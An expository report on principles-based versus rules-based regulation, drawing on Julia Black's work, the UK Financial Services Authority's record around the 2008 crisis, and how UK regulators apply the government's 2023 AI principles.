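# Principles-based and rules-based regulation in AI governance

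## Rules, principles and Julia Black's analysis of them

Whoever writes requirements for firms has to decide how specific to make them. A financial regulator can tell banks to treat their customers fairly and let them work out how, or it can prescribe what a bank must do, for whom and by when. Lawyers discuss this as a choice between principles and rules, and they call a regime "principles-based" when principles dominate its rulebook, guide the regulator's daily practice, or both. The choice is an old one in tax, accounting and financial law, and it now also arises in artificial intelligence. The UK government published a short set of AI principles in 2023, and the European Union enacted a long statute, the AI Act, in 2024.

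Much of the vocabulary for discussing the choice between rules and principles comes from Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics. Her main example was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's main financial regulator, which promoted principles-based regulation before the 2008 financial crisis and dropped the label afterwards.

### One duty in three wordings

When customers give a stockbroker orders to buy or sell securities, the regulator wants the broker to handle those orders properly and on time. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2008) words that duty in three ways. She took the example from *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007), which she wrote with two lawyers from the firm Herbert Smith.

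A bright-line rule has one simple test, usually a number. For example, a broker must execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. Anyone can tell whether the broker has done so. But some customers would get a better price if the broker spread the order over several days, and the size of an order is a poor guide to which customers need protecting. A broker can also escape the deadline by bundling small orders until they reach 10,000. Regulators call this creative compliance, which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

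A principle states the purpose and leaves the means open. In this case, the broker must pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. Bundling orders does not help the broker get around this principle, because the customers must still be treated fairly. The principle looks simple because it sets only one condition, but it does not define fairness, so a broker who takes it seriously may have to weigh as many factors as any rulebook lists.

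A detailed rule keeps the one-day deadline and adds conditions. It defines "customer" and "order", separates brokers who trade at their own discretion from those who only carry out instructions, and lists the circumstances in which a large order may take longer. If the drafters picked the right conditions, it serves its purpose better than the bright-line rule. But it is harder to apply, and every list leaves gaps that a clever broker can find.

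Black and colleagues scored the three types like this:

| Type of norm | Ease of application | Fit with purpose | Certainty | Scope for creative compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule | Low | High | High | High |

They concluded that no norm can do well on more than three of the four counts. But by their own scores, a principle could do well on all four in the rare case where it raised few factors and everyone already agreed on its meaning.

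Black argues that making a rule more precise does not make it more certain, at least beyond a certain point, although lawyers tend to assume it does. Each added condition makes the text more complex. Gaps open between the conditions and some of them conflict, so a firm with a particular case becomes less sure which one applies. For Black, a norm is certain when the regulator, the firm and any court or tribunal with a say all interpret it in the same way. For example, contract law requires "consideration" (roughly, that each side gives something in return), a term that is clear to lawyers but obscure to nearly everyone else. Fairly precise wording helps people reach a common reading, and very long wording makes this harder. This fits badly with the table's "high" certainty rating for detailed rules. The later argument seems the better one: a detailed rule is certain in the cases its drafters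 foresaw.

Firms that complain of uncertainty are often actually worried about what Black and colleagues call predictability, which is whether the regulator will punish them for an honest misreading. A firm can accept a vague norm if it knows that the regulator will respect a reasonable attempt to follow it.

Since every wording fails somewhere, Black recommends using rules and principles together, with detailed rules under the principles where firms need them and principles to catch anyone who exploits gaps in the rules. Drawing on the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, she adds that the mix should also depend on the firms being regulated. Well-informed firms that mean to comply respond to negotiation, which principles make easier. An inspector dealing with a firm that neither knows its duties nor cares about them does better to cite a bright-line rule, because a required size for fire doors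 leaves less room for argument than a general duty to run a safe workplace.

### What rules and principles cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, compared the costs of rules and standards, his word for principles. He argued that rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the right conduct in advance, and that standards cost more to use, because each firm, and whoever later judges it, has to work out what the standard requires.

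Whether a rule or a principle is cheaper overall depends on how many firms must apply it. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs £10m to write and £1,000 for each firm to apply, while a principle costs £1m to write and £10,000 for each firm to apply. The total costs are equal at 1,000 firms, and above that number the rule is cheaper. With 2,000 firms, the rule costs £12m and the principle £21m.

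If the market changes and the regulator has to rewrite the rule three times at £10m each, while the principle stays the same, the regulator's total spending on the rule rises to £40m and the threshold rises to about 4,333 firms (£39m divided by £9,000). With 2,000 firms, the rule costs £42m, twice as much as the principle. This illustrates the economic case for principles in fast-moving markets, but it assumes that firms work out what the principle requires only once. If every firm has to interpret the text again at full cost after each change, under both the rule and the principle, the threshold falls to about 1,083 firms, close to where it started.

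Kaplow argued that the cost of finding out what the law requires also affects behaviour. When that cost is low, people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule than a standard that gets its content only after they have acted. He also separated the question of how finely the law distinguishes between cases from the question of whether lawmakers supply that detail beforehand or adjudicators supply it afterwards. He restated this distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). It matters because a principle can become more detailed as it is applied. A tribunal that decides fairness cases for twenty years may end up with law as detailed as a rulebook, though firms will have paid for that detail case by case.

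### Black's types

Two regulators with the same rulebook can behave quite differently, and Black devised her types of principles-based regulation to distinguish the text from the behaviour. In 2008 she listed four: formal, substantive, "full" (both formal and substantive) and polycentric. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2010) rearranges them into two pairs: formal or substantive, and dyadic or polycentric. This report uses the 2010 version.

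Principles-based regulation is formal when principles rank above the other norms in the rulebook, so that more specific norms derive from the principles and are interpreted in light of them. The principles' rank matters more than their number. The FSA, for example, put its eleven Principles for Businesses at the head of a handbook of several thousand pages.

Regulation is substantively principles-based when the regulator supervises and enforces in a certain way, whatever form the rulebook takes. The British Columbia Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, had a principles-based statute ready in 2004, but it never came into force. The commission changed its supervision and enforcement anyway, and so had the substance without the form. A regime can also have the form without the substance. Black cites the legal scholar David Kershaw on the accounting provisions that applied to Enron, the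 American energy company whose accounting fraud became a well-known example of the failings of rules. Kershaw found that the UK had almost identical principles and rules, but that people applied them differently in the two countries.

The other pair concerns whom the principles address. In the dyadic setting, a regulator addresses them to firms, while in the polycentric setting they guide a network of regulators and other bodies, as the UK's AI principles do. Principles leave more discretion than rules, just as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed leaves a driver more to decide than a limit of 30 miles an hour. In a network, regulators themselves have that discretion, and they may use it differently. In 2009 the international body now called the Financial Stability Board issued principles on bankers' pay for national regulators to carry out. The FSA and several European bodies were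 writing their own at about the same time, and Black found that no two sets matched exactly.

### The five practices of the substantive type

Black divides the substantive type into five practices, and a regime may have only some of them. First, the regulator and firm settle what a norm means through repeated discussion, and they resolve disputes by looking to its purpose and the consequences of each reading. Second, the regulator enforces responsively, negotiating first and then applying heavier sanctions in steps if the firm does not put things right. Third, it concentrates on outcomes. Fourth, it makes firms partly responsible for working out what they should do. Fifth, it practises meta-regulation, overseeing the firm's own management and control systems.

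How well principles work depends largely on enforcement, because principles expose firms to interpretive risk, the risk that a firm reads a norm differently from whoever has the final say on its meaning. A regulator can make a misreading less likely by issuing guidance, and can make the consequences less severe, for example by accepting proper care as a defence. If it does neither and punishes every slip, firms will press for exact instructions until they get them, and the principles will turn into detailed rules.

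Focusing on outcomes can fail when the outcomes are numerical targets, because people game targets as readily as they game rules. Black points to studies of British hospitals that managed to "hit the target and miss the point". She therefore ties principles-based regulation to outcomes in qualitative terms, such as acting with integrity, which are much harder to fake but also harder to define. Firms and regulators still disagree about who should define them, since firms want more specific guidance and regulators do not want to act as unpaid consultants.

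All regulators rely on firms to some extent, because they cannot sit in every office every day, but meta-regulation relies on firms' own systems by design. Black acknowledges its weakness, which is that firms build those systems to serve their own ends, above all profit. If those ends always matched the regulator's, there would be no reason to regulate firms.

### The seven paradoxes

By 2008 the debate over principles had settled into fixed lists of advantages and drawbacks. Black thought both lists could be true of the same regime at the same time, and described seven ways principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters promise.

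Two of the paradoxes concern meaning. In the paradox of interpretation, a generally worded norm acquires a very specific meaning in practice. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not state what share of its capital a company must offer to the public, but the exchange worked to a rule of thumb of at least 10%. Regular participants knew this, but a newcomer could not have learned it from the rulebook. In the paradox of communication, senior managers understand plain language about purposes, but it confuses their lawyers, who are trained to expect settled canons of interpretation and respect for precedent. Regulators often reason differently, and may punish one firm partly to send a message to the others. Large volumes of guidance make the problem worse. Compliance staff, for example, searched FSA speeches for any hint of a change in approach.

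The paradox of compliance most directly threatens the case for principles. A principle leaves firms free to choose their methods, and its supporters expect them to use that freedom to innovate. But a compliance officer whose firm has thought of a new way to sell a product has to guess how an enforcer will interpret "fairly", perhaps years later and with hindsight. A public finding that the firm was unfair would bring a fine and damage its reputation. The safe course is to do more than the principle probably requires, or to do what every other firm does. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz had described this effect where courts interpret the principles, and Black suggests that it may be worse where regulators do, since lawyers find regulators harder to predict.

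Caution then leads firms to adopt similar practices. The regulator may accept only certain practices, or firms may treat its examples of good practice as binding. Even when neither happens, consultants carry the same model from client to client. Black reports talk of an "arms race" among financial institutions to buy the latest and most expensive compliance systems during the FSA's campaign for fair treatment of customers. She acknowledges that this account is anecdotal and that nobody had yet studied in detail what went on inside the firms.

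Black and colleagues add that a regulator may later hold a firm to a high internal standard it set voluntarily, which gives firms a reason not to aim high. They also cite research in which people facing a general norm worried more about getting it wrong and tried less creative compliance. If this is right, the same worry makes firms cautious and discourages creative compliance, so a regulator that reassures firms may find some of them returning to it.

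Enforcement can also be too weak or too harsh. If the regulator never acts on a breach of principle, nobody takes the principles seriously, and if it acts too harshly, firms demand detailed rules. The regulator needs political backing to strike this balance, because firms can always dispute what a principle means. Without support from government, the press or its own board, it may enforce the principles too leniently to avoid conflict.

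Principles give a firm's compliance department a larger job, because it has to exercise judgement instead of just checking that rules were followed. This gives strong departments more influence but leaves weak ones with more work than they can handle. Black had reason to think that many were weak, because 30% of financial institutions in a survey by the accountancy firm PwC named their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of the compliance role as a significant hurdle.

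The paradox of ethics follows from interpretive risk. Principles should encourage people to ask what the right thing to do is. But a firm that might misread a principle has a risk to manage, and once compliance becomes risk management, managers start to treat breaking the norm as an option, asking whether the firm will get caught and whether it could absorb the damage. Black accepts that this also happens under detailed rules, and leaves open whether principles make it worse. Several of the other paradoxes also arise under detailed rules, which do not fix a timid regulator or a neglected compliance department.

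Black calls trust the ultimate paradox because working together under principles can strengthen it, but the regime needs a good deal of it before it can work at all. Firms must trust the regulator to explain its goals clearly, apply them predictably and forgive honest mistakes. The regulator must trust firms to pursue the purpose of a norm rather than do as little as they can get away with. Firms that lose this trust demand detailed rules, and a regulator that loses it stops leaving firms any discretion. In either case, the regime becomes principles-based in name only. Black does not explain where the initial trust should come from.

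Perhaps "paradox" is too strong a word, because trust comes in degrees. A regulator could begin with detailed rules, introduce principles in limited areas, and give firms more latitude as they earn its trust. Black's advice to combine the types of norm leaves room for this. A regulator that adopts principles-based regulation all at once, with firms it barely knows, has no chance to build that trust first.

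### Whether a whole regime can be "principles-based"

In *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law* (2007), Lawrence Cunningham, a law professor at George Washington University, rejects the labels "rules-based" and "principles-based" for whole systems because he thinks they convey almost no information. He accepts that one can place a single provision somewhere on a line between rule and principle. But to classify a system, one would have to place every provision on that line, then account for how people apply the provisions and how they interact. Company directors' duties of loyalty and care, for instance, read like principles, but courts have applied them so often that the resulting doctrine works much like a set of rules. General prohibitions on fraud also work alongside specific lists of what a company must disclose.

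The labels may have spread because regulators wanted vaguer norms to make firms careful, or because people wanted ethics back in business after Enron. Cunningham considers both explanations but finds a third more convincing, that jurisdictions used the labels to advertise their own systems. Delaware's judges called their state's company law principles-based to keep the federal government out, British Columbia used the term to oppose Ontario's dominance of Canadian securities regulation, and the promoters of international accounting standards used it to favor those standards over the American ones.

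Black agreed with much of this in her 2008 reply. She wrote that the presence of principles does reveal little about a regime's character, which was why she had separated the formal type from the substantive. This answers one half of the objection, because calling a regime substantively principles-based is a claim about how the regulator discusses, enforces and supervises, and an observer can check that claim without classifying thousands of provisions. Her formal type is harder to defend. It depends only on which norms rank highest, so it avoids the full inventory, but it cannot account for the way principles harden through repeated use. Cunningham's example of directors' duties illustrates this hardening, and Black's own paradox of interpretation describes it.

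By 2010 Black had moved closer to his view. She wrote that calling a regime rules-based or principles-based "does not take us very far", and that it was better to ask what part each type of norm plays and should play. She thought arguments about principles were more often about how regulators should behave towards firms and who gets the final say on what a norm means, and rarely about wording.

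## The Financial Services Authority before and after 2008

In February 2007 the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, called it misleading to describe the FSA's regulation as principles-based. He said that, with 8,500 pages of rules, one could "equally" call it rule-bound (Georgosouli, 2008, *The nature of the FSA policy of rule use*). The eleven Principles for Businesses sat above these rules and were short enough to learn by heart. Principle 2 reads in full: "A firm must conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence".

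The Principles came out of a power struggle between the FSA's predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, and the industry-run self-regulatory organisations with which it shared power under a 1986 statute. The Board could not make these organisations change their rules. Its only sanction was to withdraw their recognition, which was too drastic to be much use. After long arguments, the government let the Board issue principles that bound every authorised firm, and the Board issued ten in 1992. Black thinks the main motive was to settle who was in charge.

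In April 2007 the FSA published a paper explaining why it wanted to rely more on principles. It argued that detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public, and that they dated quickly in a changing market. It also argued that senior managers and small firms could not find their way through the rules, and that the volume of rules drew attention to their letter and away from their purpose. The paper offered less supervision, and possibly lower capital requirements, to firms that the FSA considered well controlled, as Professional Adviser reported in *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*. Broadly worded principles do not require a regulator to supervise less, but the FSA offered the two together.

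Politicians liked principles-based regulation because London was competing with New York for financial business. A report by the consultants McKinsey for New York's mayor and one of its senators recommended the approach for the United States, and the US Treasury Secretary, Hank Paulson, made a similar suggestion. But Roel Campos, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, compared London's junior stock market to a casino, though he later said that the press had taken his words out of context. In September 2007, the European commissioner Charlie McCreevy told a parliamentary committee that "light touch", principles-based regulation was best for finance, in the same week that the British bank Northern Rock needed emergency funds from the Bank of England.

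### Citigroup's bond trades

One of the best arguments for principles-based regulation came from a trade that nobody had thought to prohibit. MTS, an electronic platform for European government bonds, required its dealers to post firm prices for set periods each day, so there were always large standing offers to buy. Four Citigroup traders in London saw that they could accept nearly all of these offers at once if they adapted their software, a plan they nicknamed "Dr Evil".

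The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2005) to Citigroup describes what the bank's traders did on 2 August 2004. They spent the morning buying bond futures, whose prices move closely with those of the bonds. At about half past ten they sold €11.3bn of bonds on MTS in 18 seconds, nearly as much as the platform usually handled in a day. They had meant to sell €8bn to €9bn in total but sold €12.9bn across all markets, partly because they had guessed that a fifth or more of their orders would fail. Within ten minutes, the standing offers for the 119 bonds they had targeted fell from about €12.4bn to €195m. An hour after the sale they bought back €3.8bn of bonds at lower prices, and they ended the day with a profit of £9.96m.

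According to Black, no specific rule prohibited any of this. The FSA relied on Principle 2 and Principle 3, the latter of which requires a firm to organise and control its affairs responsibly, with adequate risk management. It found that the bank's compliance, legal and independent risk staff had not reviewed the plan. The executive who approved the plan had been told to expect a position of 25,000 to 40,000 futures contracts, but the traders built one equivalent to about 55,000. The FSA fined Citigroup £4m and made it give up the profit. The Irish Times reported in *Citigroup fined €21m over bond trade* that the two together were the second-largest penalty the FSA had ever imposed.

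MTS responded with a bright-line rule. Two days after the trades, it capped how much anyone could sell at €1bn in any two minutes or a fifth of recent average trading, whichever was greater. It withdrew the cap five weeks later. The cap would have stopped the Citigroup sale if it had been in place earlier.

Varma (2005) criticised the fine in *FSA order on Citigroup misguided*, saying that the trades had exposed flaws in the market and asking whether a firm could now be penalised merely for trading in large amounts. GlobalCapital, in *FSA sends confusing signal with 14m Citigroup fine*, complained that the notice did little to clear up the ambiguity surrounding the trade. These criticisms are fair to the finding under Principle 2. The FSA accepted that Citigroup had not set out to disrupt the market and had not been reckless, but called the bank careless for failing to foresee the disruption,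 which leaves traders unsure how large a sale is too large. The finding under Principle 3 is easier to defend, because a bank whose traders exceed the position their manager approved has poor controls on almost any reading.

### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA built a programme of supervision for the retail market on Principle 6, which requires firms to treat customers fairly. It set six outcomes for firms to deliver and made them collect evidence that they were doing so. Firms had to send "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales staff. They also had to show fairness at every stage of a product's life, including its design, marketing, the commission paid to sellers and the service after the sale. Black considers this programme very far from light-touch regulation.

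The programme also shows how a regulator and the firms it regulates dispute the meaning of a principle. Firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold suitable products. The FSA refused, because customers often cannot judge a complicated financial product and may be happy with one that is wrong for them.

The benefit to customers is less clear. In 2010 the new coalition government criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to retail customers. Banks later paid tens of billions of pounds in compensation for mis-sold payment protection insurance, some of it sold while the programme was running. The programme is good evidence that a regulator can supervise intrusively based on a single principle, but much weaker evidence that doing so prevents mis-selling.

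### Northern Rock

The FSA supervised banks' financial soundness quite differently. Adair Turner, who became its chairman in September 2008, described the old approach to a parliamentary committee in February 2009. Supervisors made sure that a bank had procedures, systems and reporting lines, and left the business decisions to its managers. They believed that markets corrected themselves and that managers were best placed to judge their own risks. The law seemed to support them, because it required the FSA to have regard to the responsibilities of those who ran firms. The FSA increasingly cited this duty to justify staying out of firms' business decisions.

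Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north-east of England, raised much of its money from financial markets and relatively little from depositors. This worked until August 2007, when the markets stopped lending. By mid-September the Bank of England was supporting Northern Rock and depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings.

The FSA practised risk-based supervision, directing its staff and time to the firms and activities that most threatened its objectives. About eighteen months before Northern Rock collapsed, an internal panel decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The longer gap depended on "close and continuous" monitoring between reviews, which was supposed to alert supervisors to any new danger. In practice, Black writes, the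 monitoring was remote and ad hoc, while the rest of the organisation assumed that much more of it was going on.

In March 2008 the FSA published a summary of its internal audit, which appears in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision*. The auditors found that supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers on how their business would cope if markets changed. Too few people were working on the bank, their managers did not check the work properly, and they made poor use of the information about risk that the FSA already had. The last failing looks worse given a *Financial Times* report, mentioned in Ford's *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), that an FSA exercise in 2004 had identified the danger Northern Rock posed to the financial system. Ford adds that the division responsible for large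 retail groups lost about twenty staff between 2004 and 2008, although it also had to run Treating Customers Fairly and introduce new international capital standards. Treating Customers Fairly, the FSA's most intrusive use of a principle, may therefore have taken staff time away from checking whether banks were sound.

The FSA's board said that better supervision might not have saved the bank. The board had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a supervisor who spotted the danger in 2006 would still have had to make a profitable bank change how it funded itself.

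### Wording, supervision or politics

People who blamed the crisis on principles-based regulation could have meant that the norms were too vague, that supervisors were too deferential, or that politicians wanted supervisors to be deferential.

The case against the Principles' wording is the weakest, because the Principles had little to do with how the FSA supervised banks. The FSA designed its risk-scoring system at about the same time as the Principles, but in a separate part of the organisation, and Black found no real connection between them. Supervisors were told to start with "risks not rules". The FSA used the Principles later, when deciding whether to punish a firm for something that had already gone wrong. Black saw no reason they could not have helped set the supervisors' agenda from the start.

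Ford points out that the United States, with its more rules-based system, fared at least as badly as Britain. Many of the worst problems arose in markets and firms that regulation hardly covered. Her most striking example is an SEC programme for five large investment banks, which had seven staff and completed no inspections in the eighteen months before one of the banks, Bear Stearns, collapsed. The programme is not a clean test of detailed rules, though, because it let the banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. It failed in much the same way as the FSA did, through thin supervision of firms' own systems.

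Wording may have mattered for capital requirements. Ford defends principles, but she suggests that these requirements might work better as bright-line rules, at least in the short term, because such rules limit complexity and save regulators effort. A supervisor can enforce a fixed minimum without having to win a technical argument with a bank about its risk model.

The evidence against the supervision is much stronger, and most of it comes from the FSA's own auditors. However, they placed Northern Rock at the extreme end of the firms they reviewed, so its supervision was not typical. Checking firms' systems and leaving their strategy alone was general FSA policy, which Turner attributed partly to politics. He told the committee that politicians had never pressed the FSA to look harder at banks' business models, and had instead asked, "Can you not make your regulation a bit more light touch?"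 Both main parties had made speeches to that effect.

Turner had not made the decisions he was criticising, and it suited the FSA to share the blame with politicians. But the FSA's Treating Customers Fairly initiative supports his account. Under the same Principles, the FSA was intrusive towards firms that sold to the public and deferential towards big banks. Black argues that this was because consumers are voters and retail business was much less likely to move abroad. This explains the treatment of international investment banks better than that of Northern Rock, a Newcastle mortgage lender that was not going to leave the country. The FSA's own staffing and management seem to have mattered more in that case.

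### What the FSA changed

The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" in March 2008, when the FSA published the Northern Rock audit. The FSA changed the label to "outcomes-focused" regulation a year later, after the banking collapses of autumn 2008. In March 2009 Hector Sants, who had announced the Citigroup fine and was now chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". He also said that "people should be very frightened of the FSA", in a speech that Investment Executive reported.

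The Turner Review, the FSA's official account of the crisis, appeared the same month. It blamed excessive faith in markets and, according to Ford, barely mentioned principles-based regulation.

The FSA substantially changed how it supervised the largest banks. Black reports that the number of supervisory staff rose by 30%. Before the crisis, about 60% of resources had gone to checking how firms treated customers and 40% to checking whether they were financially sound. The FSA reversed that split. A central risk division had to approve every supervisory plan, and one of its members had to attend every important supervisory meeting. Supervisors were now supposed to question a bank's business model and step in if they thought its managers had judged badly.

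The FSA also became stricter about who ran firms. It had always had to approve senior appointments, but the process was largely administrative and mainly checked for criminal convictions, including driving offences. After the crisis it began to test whether candidates were competent. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 people and rejected 25. There were stories that it had discouraged others from applying.

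The FSA's fines rose by 53% in 2009–10. Under a policy announced in March 2010, it could fine a firm up to 20% of its revenue from the business in question, and an individual up to 40% of their pay. It had also begun to pursue senior people personally. Paul Briant of the furniture chain Land of Leather was the first chief executive of a listed company to be fined. He paid £14,000 in 2008 for letting untrained staff sell payment protection insurance.

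The FSA kept its eleven Principles. It had once assured firms that it would not punish them for breaching a Principle alone, but such cases made up 30% of its enforcement actions by 2006–07 and 44% in 2007–08. This rise came before the worst of the crisis, while the FSA still called itself principles-based, and it continued to bring such cases afterwards.

### Whether principles had failed

Sants's remark does not fit Northern Rock very well. The auditors were mainly concerned that the business depended on markets staying open, and honest managers can make that mistake. Ford describes both dishonesty in the financial industry before the crisis and firms that misjudged risks to themselves. A regulator has to guard against both, but fear of the regulator mainly deters dishonesty.

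Black drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Sants. She argued that if Treating Customers Fairly and the growing number of cases based on Principles were what the FSA meant by principles-based regulation, then the trouble with its supervision of banks was that it was "not principles based enough". The comparison with retail supervision partly supports her. The FSA checked banks' internal systems and made their managers responsible for the results, which are both among the practices by which she defines the substantive type, but it did not seriously test the results. Its bank supervision was therefore only partly principles-based, and the part it adopted relied on trusting banks. But Black also wrote that the loss of trust in senior managers might prove fatal to substantive principles-based regulation. She added that the failure of detailed rules would not surprise scholars of regulation,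 who had never expected much of them, and that the failure of newer techniques, such as principles and reliance on firms' own systems, deserved the most thought.

Ford argues that the crisis does not discredit principles-based regulation "as that form of regulation is properly understood", because the proper version includes active oversight and meaningful enforcement. This makes her claim hard to refute, since any regime that fails through weak oversight no longer counts as an example. The FSA's own 2007 paper had promised well-run firms less supervision, so the version with weak oversight was not just a misunderstanding by outsiders. Ford was also defending a position she already held, as she had written the research on principles for a Canadian government panel that recommended them.

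Ford's practical conditions are more useful than her definition. She says a regulator needs enough staff, reliable information about firms, the expertise to check that information independently, and enough scepticism to disbelieve it. In Northern Rock's case, the FSA lacked at least the first two. Ford adds that principles may need more staff than rules, because officials have to discuss with firms what the principles mean. Adopting principles is therefore probably a poor way for a government to save money on regulators.

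### The successors

Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided its work. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over the oversight of customer treatment and market conduct, and kept the Principles for Businesses.

The Prudential Regulation Authority wrote a similar set, called the Fundamental Rules, and in 2024 used them against the same Citigroup company that the FSA had fined in 2005. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a penalty of £33.88m for breaches of three Fundamental Rules, one of which repeats the old Principle 2 word for word. This time the regulator could also cite a specific rule, which requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls.

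The Senior Managers Regime grew out of a parliamentary inquiry into banking standards, which reported in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame for failures by hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a requirement in that area, the regulator can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. "Reasonable steps" is as open-ended as any of the Principles, but a named person is now accountable for meeting that standard. Most other financial firms came under a version of the regime in 2019.

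The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, added a twelfth Principle: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Where this Principle applies, it replaces the older duty to treat customers fairly. Like the FSA's programme, the Consumer Duty covers a product from design to after-sales service and requires firms to collect evidence of how their customers fare. The FCA published more than a hundred pages of guidance to explain it.

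## The UK's AI principles from the 2023 white paper to December 2026

In March 2023, four months before the Consumer Duty took effect, the UK government proposed to govern artificial intelligence by principles too. Its white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, contains five:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep looking for risks and managing them.
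- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and get an explanation that suits the risks.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee their AI systems and make clear who answers for them.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

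The white paper describes AI by two characteristics that make it hard to regulate, rather than giving a fixed definition. AI systems are adaptive, because developers train them on data and they can pick up patterns that no programmer specified. This makes it hard to explain why a system produced a particular result. Some are also autonomous, meaning they act without a person approving each step, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible. Regulators could write narrower definitions for their own sectors.

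The government wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. For example, it said that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothing shop needs different treatment from similar software used in medical diagnosis. Existing regulators would therefore apply the principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had. The government feared that rigid new legal requirements would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. The FSA had made a similar argument about detailed rules in 2007.

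The white paper anticipated a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, to be introduced after a trial period and once Parliament had time. A regulator under such a duty must consider the principles properly but can still decide that something else matters more. The government also planned to monitor the whole framework centrally, assess risks that crossed sectors and look for gaps between regulators.

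### What the principles oblige anyone to do

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responded to its consultation in February 2024 and left this design largely unchanged. It kept the "due regard" duty under review, offered regulators £10m to build their AI skills, and asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. In guidance issued the same day, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), the government told regulators that the principles were voluntary and that each regulator could decide how to consider them.

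Regulators for finance, data protection, competition, communications, medicines and other fields published their plans that spring. Several matched the five principles to laws they already enforced, so "fairness" meant different things to different regulators. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes fairness to mean mainly good outcomes for retail customers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, asks whether the bank used the applicant's personal data fairly. The Equality and Human Rights Commission asks whether the bank discriminated unlawfully.

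The regulators also have different enforcement powers. The FCA can impose fines of any size, and the Information Commissioner can fine a company up to £17.5m or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The equality commission cannot fine anyone, so it has to rely on investigations, legal notices and the courts.

In Black's terms, the AI principles are polycentric, because the government addressed them to a network of regulators. They are not formal, because no rulebook derives from them. Whether a regulator is substantively principles-based about AI depends on how it already supervised firms. The FSA could fine a firm for breaching a Principle, as it fined Citigroup, but nobody can fine a firm for breaching an AI principle. A firm whose use of AI treats people unfairly faces legal consequences only if it also breaks some other law.

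Many regulators must by law consider economic growth but may ignore the AI principles. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, questioned three national regulators about AI, it asked how they balanced their growth duty against safety. The "due regard" duty would have corrected the imbalance between growth and the principles with few drawbacks, so it is odd that the government has left it aside for so long.

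Before the white paper, Black had written about AI regulation with Andrew Murray, another law professor at the London School of Economics. Their paper *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (2019) places AI in a line of disruptive technologies that runs from steam-powered factories to biotechnology. It proposes a framework for identifying the key elements of a regulatory regime and how they interact, as a basis for designing a new one for AI. On this approach, a list of principles is one element among several, and its effect depends on the others, such as regulators' knowledge and powers. The white paper supplied the principles and mostly left the other elements unchanged.

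### The Financial Conduct Authority

The FCA is a favourable test of the UK's approach because it can already enforce the Principles for Businesses, which it inherited from the FSA, and so does not need the AI principles to have legal force. In April 2024 it matched the AI principles to its existing requirements. For example, the Consumer Duty covers fairness, the Senior Managers Regime covers accountability, and the rules on handling complaints cover redress. In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan to introduce extra rules for AI.

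Relying on existing duties works well where the harm is visible in the outcome. Suppose an insurer's pricing model learns to charge loyal customers more because they rarely shop around. The FCA can ask whether the prices give those customers fair value, and the insurer has to produce the evidence. The FCA does not have to show how the model set its prices or find a rule that mentions AI. Harm is harder to find when it falls on a group too small to show up in the firm's averages, or when customers never learn that AI made the decision.

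In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the government and the financial regulators "are not doing enough" about the risks of AI in finance, MLex (2026) reported. The committee wanted stress tests for shocks caused by AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when AI causes harm. It also wanted the government to bring AI companies that are critical to the financial sector under regulatory oversight by the same date. The government already had the power to do this but had not used it.

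The committee's report also covered opaque credit decisions, algorithms that might exclude vulnerable customers, and unregulated financial advice from chatbots, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*. Some contributors feared that AI trading systems would copy one another and amplify a market panic. The Consumer Duty does little to prevent this, because firms could all treat their own customers well and still sell the same assets at once.

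Firms have also asked for clarity about how regulators would interpret their existing duties, which is close to what Black and colleagues call predictability. When the Bank of England and the FCA consulted on AI in 2022, respondents mostly saw little use in a regulatory definition of AI or a new senior manager responsibility for it. They were more interested in guidance that included examples of good practice and that the regulators would keep up to date.

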